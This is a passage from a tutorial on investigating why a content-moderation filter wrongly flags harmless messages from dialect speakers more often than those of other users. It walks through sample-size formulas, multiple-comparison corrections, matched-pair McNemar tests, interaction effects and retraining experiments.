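| Abusive messages missed per 1,000 | 100 | 105 | 190 |

Both repairs cut the false positive rate to 3%, the rate for other users. Only the first removes the errors that the team predicted, and it causes the classifier to miss little additional abuse. The prediction should cover other users too, because if the word itself raises the score, their harmless messages containing "murder" should also pass more often.

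The team should change one component at a time. If it adds the "murder" examples, corrects the labels and lowers the weight on spelling all at once, it can't tell which change helped. To separate the first two changes, it could train four versions of the filter: one with neither change, one with only the new examples, one with only the corrected labels, and one with both. A fifth version, trained with the same number of extra harmless messages that don't contain "murder", would show how much of the improvement comes from adding any harmless text. Each version needs several training runs because results vary between runs, as they did when Kim and colleagues retrained a filter on balanced dialect data.

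Even a correct prediction doesn't show how the filter acquired the fault, because new examples of "murder" could correct it whether the original training data were lopsided or mislabelled.

A failed repair doesn't rule out a cause either. Suppose a filter flags messages that score above 0.5, and a harmless message contains both "murder" and the spelling "yu". The message would score 0.2 without these features, and each adds 0.4, so it scores 1.0. Correcting the filter's response to either feature alone would lower the score to 0.6, which is still high enough to be flagged. The repair would seem to fail, but the drop in score would show that the feature contributed. Correcting both responses would lower the score to 0.2 and remove the flag.

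## How should an investigation be ordered, and how much data does it need?

The safety team in the running case should start with checks that take little work and could end the investigation early. Retraining the filter should come later because it takes the most work of any test, and it can close the gap between 8% and 3% without showing what caused it.

The team can settle a few questions by emailing the filter's engineers, who know whether the platform translates messages before scoring them and whether the filter receives any record of a user's dialect or region. If the answer to both is no, the team can rule out translation faults and any direct use of such a record. It then has to confirm that the gap is real, write down what each remaining explanation predicts, and test those predictions, starting with the tests that need the fewest resources.

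### Is the gap real?

Dialect speakers had complained that the filter kept blocking them, so the team sampled 1,000 harmless messages from dialect speakers and 1,000 from other users. The filter flagged 80 of the dialect speakers' messages and 30 of the other users' messages. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in flag rates runs from about 3 to 7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

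A smaller sample would have been enough. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the amount of data an audit needs. For two groups of equal size with false positive rates p₁ and p₂, it becomes

harmless messages per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will wrongly report a gap in 5% of cases where none exists. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap of the stated size, at 80%. For 8% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0291) / 0.0025, or about 322.

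| What the team wants to detect | Harmless messages per group |
|---|---|
| 8% against 3% | 322 |
| 8% against 3%, and that the gap exceeds 2 points | 895 |
| 8% against 5% | 1,055 |
| 5% against 3% | 1,500 |

The second row applies if the team has decided in advance to tolerate a gap of up to 2 points. Singh and colleagues include such a tolerance in their test and suggest basing it on the unfairness of whatever the system replaced. Only harmless messages count towards these totals, so if a fifth of the sampled messages are abusive, the team needs to sample about 400 per group to get 322 harmless ones.

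An audit with too little data can easily miss a large gap. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient records for 16 diseases. Error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average, but the difference was not significant for any disease. The smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease in question, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. A team that finds no significant gap should therefore report the smallest gap it could have reliably detected.

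### The worst of ten groups

The calculation changes if nobody complained and the team instead compared ten groups and picked out the worst. Suppose the filter's actual false positive rate is 5% for all ten groups, and the team samples 200 harmless messages from each. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.54 percentage points. With ten measurements, the highest and lowest are on average 3.08 standard errors apart, so chance alone produces an average gap of about 4.7 points between the best and worst groups.

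This is almost as large as the gap in the running case. If the team then compared only the two extreme groups with an ordinary two-sample test, a 4.7-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.03 and look like a real difference.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common ways to summarise differences among many groups all exaggerate them. They recommend using the variance of the groups' rates, which is easy to correct:

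corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error.

If the ten measured rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, their variance would be 4. Subtracting 1.54², or about 2.4, leaves 1.6, so the true rates would probably have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Lum and colleagues studied a model that predicted income from census records. The share of high earners it identified seemed to differ clearly by race and age, but after correction they could no longer rule out that there was no difference.

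Other methods test each group and correct for the number of groups tested. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate lower bounds on disparities that hold for all groups at once. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines a tolerance with a standard correction that limits the share of false discoveries. Software that searches for badly treated groups needs particular care because it may compare thousands of them. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), when the search tool SliceLine was set to be sensitive enough to find real differences, it also reported far too many groups that didn't differ.

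The simplest remedy is to draw a new sample from the group that seems to be misjudged and from everyone else. In the running case, the complaint named the dialect before anyone compared groups, so the team can use its p-value without correcting it.

### How often do people guess the cause correctly?

The team will probably read the 80 wrongly flagged messages next and look for a pattern, which is a good way to get ideas but a poor way to test them.

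Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, surveyed ten papers that analysed the mistakes of language systems. Each paper had examined only 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. The researchers also asked ten people who had built question-answering systems to reproduce the category of answers with "imprecise" boundaries from a published error analysis. The participants rated the accuracy of their versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but those versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of the system's errors.

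Four of the ten also suspected that the system made mistakes when a passage contained several names, dates or numbers of the type it was looking for. For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, the system named the man who arranged the 1996 version. Wu and colleagues found 192 such errors. But the system was 79% accurate on passages with a rival answer like this, compared with 80% on all questions of this kind. Rival answers therefore hardly mattered overall, which nobody could have discovered by reading only the errors.

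The suspected cause did explain some of the errors. When Wu and colleagues deleted the rival answer from the 192 passages, the system answered 48% of the questions correctly. That figure may overstate the effect, because removing a wrong answer makes a right one more likely, whatever caused the mistake.

The safety team could make the same error with the word "murder". Even if 50 of the 80 wrongly flagged messages contain it, the team can't conclude that the word causes the wrong flags without also knowing how many harmless messages with "murder" the filter let through.

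In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues measured how often such guesses are right. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images that had been given to an object-recognition model, and asked them to describe the kind of image it did badly on. Some sets came from two "slice discovery" tools, which grouped similar images with many errors. Other sets were random samples of errors. The researchers then checked the model's accuracy on up to 40 images that matched each description, and counted a guess as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below normal.

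| Source of the images | Guesses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, a slice discovery tool | 49% |
| Domino, a slice discovery tool | 73% |
| All testable guesses (70 of 136) | 51% |

Of the tools, only Domino was reliably better than choosing errors at random. A guess that fitted nearly all the images in a set was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. This can happen because the tools pick out errors, so a set might contain 20 snowy stop signs that the model missed even though it recognises most snowy stop signs. For three quarters of the tools' sets, the three students who saw the set did not all give the same explanation.

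The 51% is not an estimate for safety classifiers, because the students were guessing about photographs and a description counted as wrong even if the group had a real gap of 15 points. Still, claims about groups of patients in medicine have fared no better. According to *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of sub group claims* (2017), researchers' own data supported only 46 of 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in some group of patients. Other researchers had tried to confirm 5 of those 46, and none of the attempts produced a significant result.

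### Fixing the predictions in advance

Before running the test, the team should write down each explanation, the result it predicts and the size of effect that would count, to avoid fooling itself. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes a medical checklist with a similar criterion, whether researchers correctly predicted the direction of a group difference in advance.

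In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set such limits for explanations of chatbot behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They count a claim about a cause as true if the edit changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changes the rate by at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. They rely on these measured changes rather than the investigator's written explanations, which they warn are often compelling but in many cases probably partly wrong. Testing a filter with a five-point gap would require much lower limits and many more messages.

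The team should also test each explanation on messages other than those that suggested it. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this for AI agents by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. For example, if an agent fails to save a report after analysing a spreadsheet, they give it a database query task that also ends with saving a file. They use at least three new tasks and attribute the failure to the agent's general behaviour only if it recurs in at least two thirds of them.

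Random mistakes can easily satisfy this rule. A task counts if the mistake appears in any of several attempts, and an agent that makes the mistake at random a third of the time has a 70% chance of making it at least once in three attempts. Comparison tasks without the trigger would make the test stronger. To test the word "murder", the team would write new harmless messages about cookery, sport and films, each with and without the word.

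The table shows what each cause predicts if it acts alone. The last row gives the results that the team will obtain.

| Cause | Relabel test messages | Compare like with like | Rewrite in dialect | Add typos instead | Retrain or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong test labels | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | No effect | No effect | Filter needs no repair |
| Composition | Gap stays | Gap closes | No effect | No effect | Fixing the troublesome message type helps both groups |
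| Wrong training labels | Gap stays or grows | Gap stays | More flags | Little effect | Correcting labels helps more than changing random ones |
| Vocabulary | Gap stays | Gap stays | More flags, only with certain words | Little effect | Harmless examples with those words help |
| Unfamiliar text | Gap stays | Gap stays | More flags | Equally many extra flags | Any additional dialect text helps |
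| Wide threshold | Gap stays | Gap stays | More flags, from scores near the threshold | Some extra flags | A higher threshold for everyone narrows the gap |
| Dialect itself | Gap stays | Gap stays | More flags, whatever the words | Little effect | Training for equal scores on both versions helps |
| Running case | No change | 5 points become 3 | +3 points | +1 point | Still to do |

Wrong training labels, vocabulary and the dialect itself would produce much the same results in every column but the last. If one of them is responsible, the tests that take little effort can narrow the list of possible causes but can't identify which of the three it is.

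### Relabelling, then comparing like with like

Relabelling comes first because every later error rate depends on the labels. The team gives annotators who speak the dialect a mixed batch of messages from both groups, without the filter's scores or the old labels. The batch includes messages that the first reviewers called harmful as well as those they called harmless, because corrections to the false positives alone could only lower the false positive rate. How much the annotators agree with one another also shows whether people can judge the messages from the text alone, as the comparison with native speakers did for hate speech.

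In the running case, the rates are still 8% and 3% with the new labels. This rules out wrong test labels as the cause of the gap, but not wrong training labels, because the annotators haven't seen the training data.

Investigators can compare the groups on the same mix of message types using the messages they already have, provided each message's type is recorded. Weighting other users' messages so that both groups have the same share of quoted abuse raises other users' false positive rate from 3% to 5%, so the difference in message mix accounts for two points of the five-point gap.

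The other three points are less certain than the original gap. Only 100 of the other users' 1,000 messages quote abuse, and the weighting counts each of them twice. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap is about 0.6 to 5.4 points, so the team needs a more precise test.

### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

The team draws 800 new harmless messages from other users and asks dialect speakers to rewrite them, keeping the meaning and tone. The filter then scores both versions.

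| | Filter flags dialect version | Filter passes dialect version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags standard version | 12 | 12 |
| Filter passes standard version | 36 | 740 |

The filter flags 24 of the standard versions (3%) and 48 of the dialect versions (6%), so rewriting raises the flag rate by 3 percentage points. The filter treats both versions alike in 752 pairs, which add equally to both rates. The whole difference therefore comes from the other 48 pairs, called discordant pairs, in which the filter flags one version and passes the other.

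If the dialect made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and the filter would flag the dialect version in about 24 of the 48. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from that even split. With *b* pairs flagged only in dialect and *c* flagged only in the standard language, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 12.

If there were no real effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 12 about 0.05% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.0005. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives a p-value of 0.0007. The exact calculation is safer when there are few discordant pairs.

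If the filter were erratic, the evidence for the same 3-point effect could be much weaker. If it flagged 136 messages only in dialect and 112 only in the standard language, the difference would still be 24 messages, but the test statistic would be 2.3 and the p-value about 0.13. The team should also read the 12 messages that the filter flagged only in the standard version, since the rewriting may have removed a word that triggers the filter.

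Pairing reduces the data the team needs. With results like these, about 520 pairs give 80% power, while two independent samples would need roughly 750 messages each. But the pairs must be independent of one another. Rewriting 80 messages in ten ways each would also make 800 pairs, but they would contain less information than 800 independent pairs, and McNemar's test would overstate the certainty of the result.

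The size of the effect is uncertain despite the low p-value, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.7 points. The low p-value also doesn't mean that the effect is large.

### How much of the effect would any odd text produce?

To find out, the team adds enough typos to the same 800 standard messages to make them about as unfamiliar to the filter as the dialect versions. The typos raise the false positive rate from 3% to 4%.

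The team should compare the dialect and typo versions directly, again with McNemar's test, because comparing the two p-values can't show that dialect matters and typos don't. If the filter flagged 30 messages only in dialect and 14 only with typos, the statistic would be 16² / 44, or 5.8, and the p-value about 0.02. That is reasonable evidence that the filter penalises something in the dialect versions besides their unfamiliarity.

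Some of that effect may still be due to a more casual tone, which a set of rewrites in casual standard language would measure.

### The verdict

The team can now divide the five points roughly as follows:

- two points come from what dialect speakers write about, mainly their more frequent quotations of abuse;
- one point comes from the filter's poor handling of unfamiliar text;
- two points come from something more specific to the dialect versions, such as vocabulary, grammar or tone.

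The original conclusion that "the dialect is the cause" was therefore partly right. About three of the five points depend on how messages are worded, but a filter that ignored dialect would still flag dialect speakers more often.

When a filter's errors have two causes, an audit that names only one would lead the people fixing the filter to leave the other in place. Roy and colleagues tested their audit procedure on 48 synthetic datasets that each had both a misleading input and wrong labels. The procedure could return only one answer, which was the model in 21 cases and the labels in 27.

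They also ran the procedure on 48 datasets where a misleading input caused the disparity, but gave it a list of unrelated inputs to test. It never found the cause, and in 36 of the datasets it reported no material disparity. The safety team's report should therefore state what the team changed in the rewrites.

### Why the parts need not add up

In the running case, composition adds two points and wording adds three, for a total of exactly five. The two effects can be added because the causes don't affect each other, as the false positive rates show.

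| | Standard wording | Dialect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' mix of messages | 3% | 6% |
| Dialect speakers' mix of messages | 5% | 8% |

Dialect wording adds 3 points in both rows. But suppose the two middle rates, 6% and 5%, were both 4%. Starting from 3%, changing the wording or the mix alone would add 1 point, so the two causes would seem to explain only two of the five points. Starting from 8%, removing either one would subtract 4 points, so they would seem to explain eight points. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the causes interact, and most of the gap appears only when both are present.

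This can easily happen with a threshold. For example, a message might need a score of 0.7 to be flagged. Quoting abuse might raise its score from 0.4 to 0.6, and dialect wording might raise it from 0.4 to 0.55. Neither alone would get the message flagged, but together they would raise its score to 0.75. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that have several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of a disease attributed to each exposure can add up to more than 100%.

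The team can check for an interaction by having dialect speakers' own messages rewritten in the standard language. If the causes don't interact, the false positive rate on these messages should fall from 8% to about 5%. If it falls to 4%, the team should report all four rates instead of giving each cause a share.

### Retraining as the final test

The team can now justify retraining, because it knows what to change and what result to expect. It plans two repairs to the training data: adding harmless quotations of abuse and adding harmless messages in the dialect. If each repair worked perfectly and the causes did not interact, the false positive rates would be as follows.

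| Added training data | Dialect speakers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 3% |
| Harmless quotations | 4% | 1% |
| Harmless dialect messages | 5% | 3% |
| Both | 1% | 1% |

Real repairs will be less complete, but the pattern is still a demanding test. Adding quotations should help both groups, while adding dialect messages should help only dialect speakers. If the quotations helped only dialect speakers, the team would have misunderstood the composition effect, even if the gap closed.

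To test whether wrong training labels contributed, the team could have dialect speakers relabel the dialect messages already in the training data, then train another version of the classifier on the corrected labels. As a control, the team could train a version with the same number of labels changed at random.

All the versions should score the same new messages, which the team has not used to find explanations or choose training examples. Each message then has a verdict from every version, so the team can use McNemar's test again, this time to compare two versions of the filter instead of two wordings. The new messages must include abuse from both groups so that the team can also measure false negatives.
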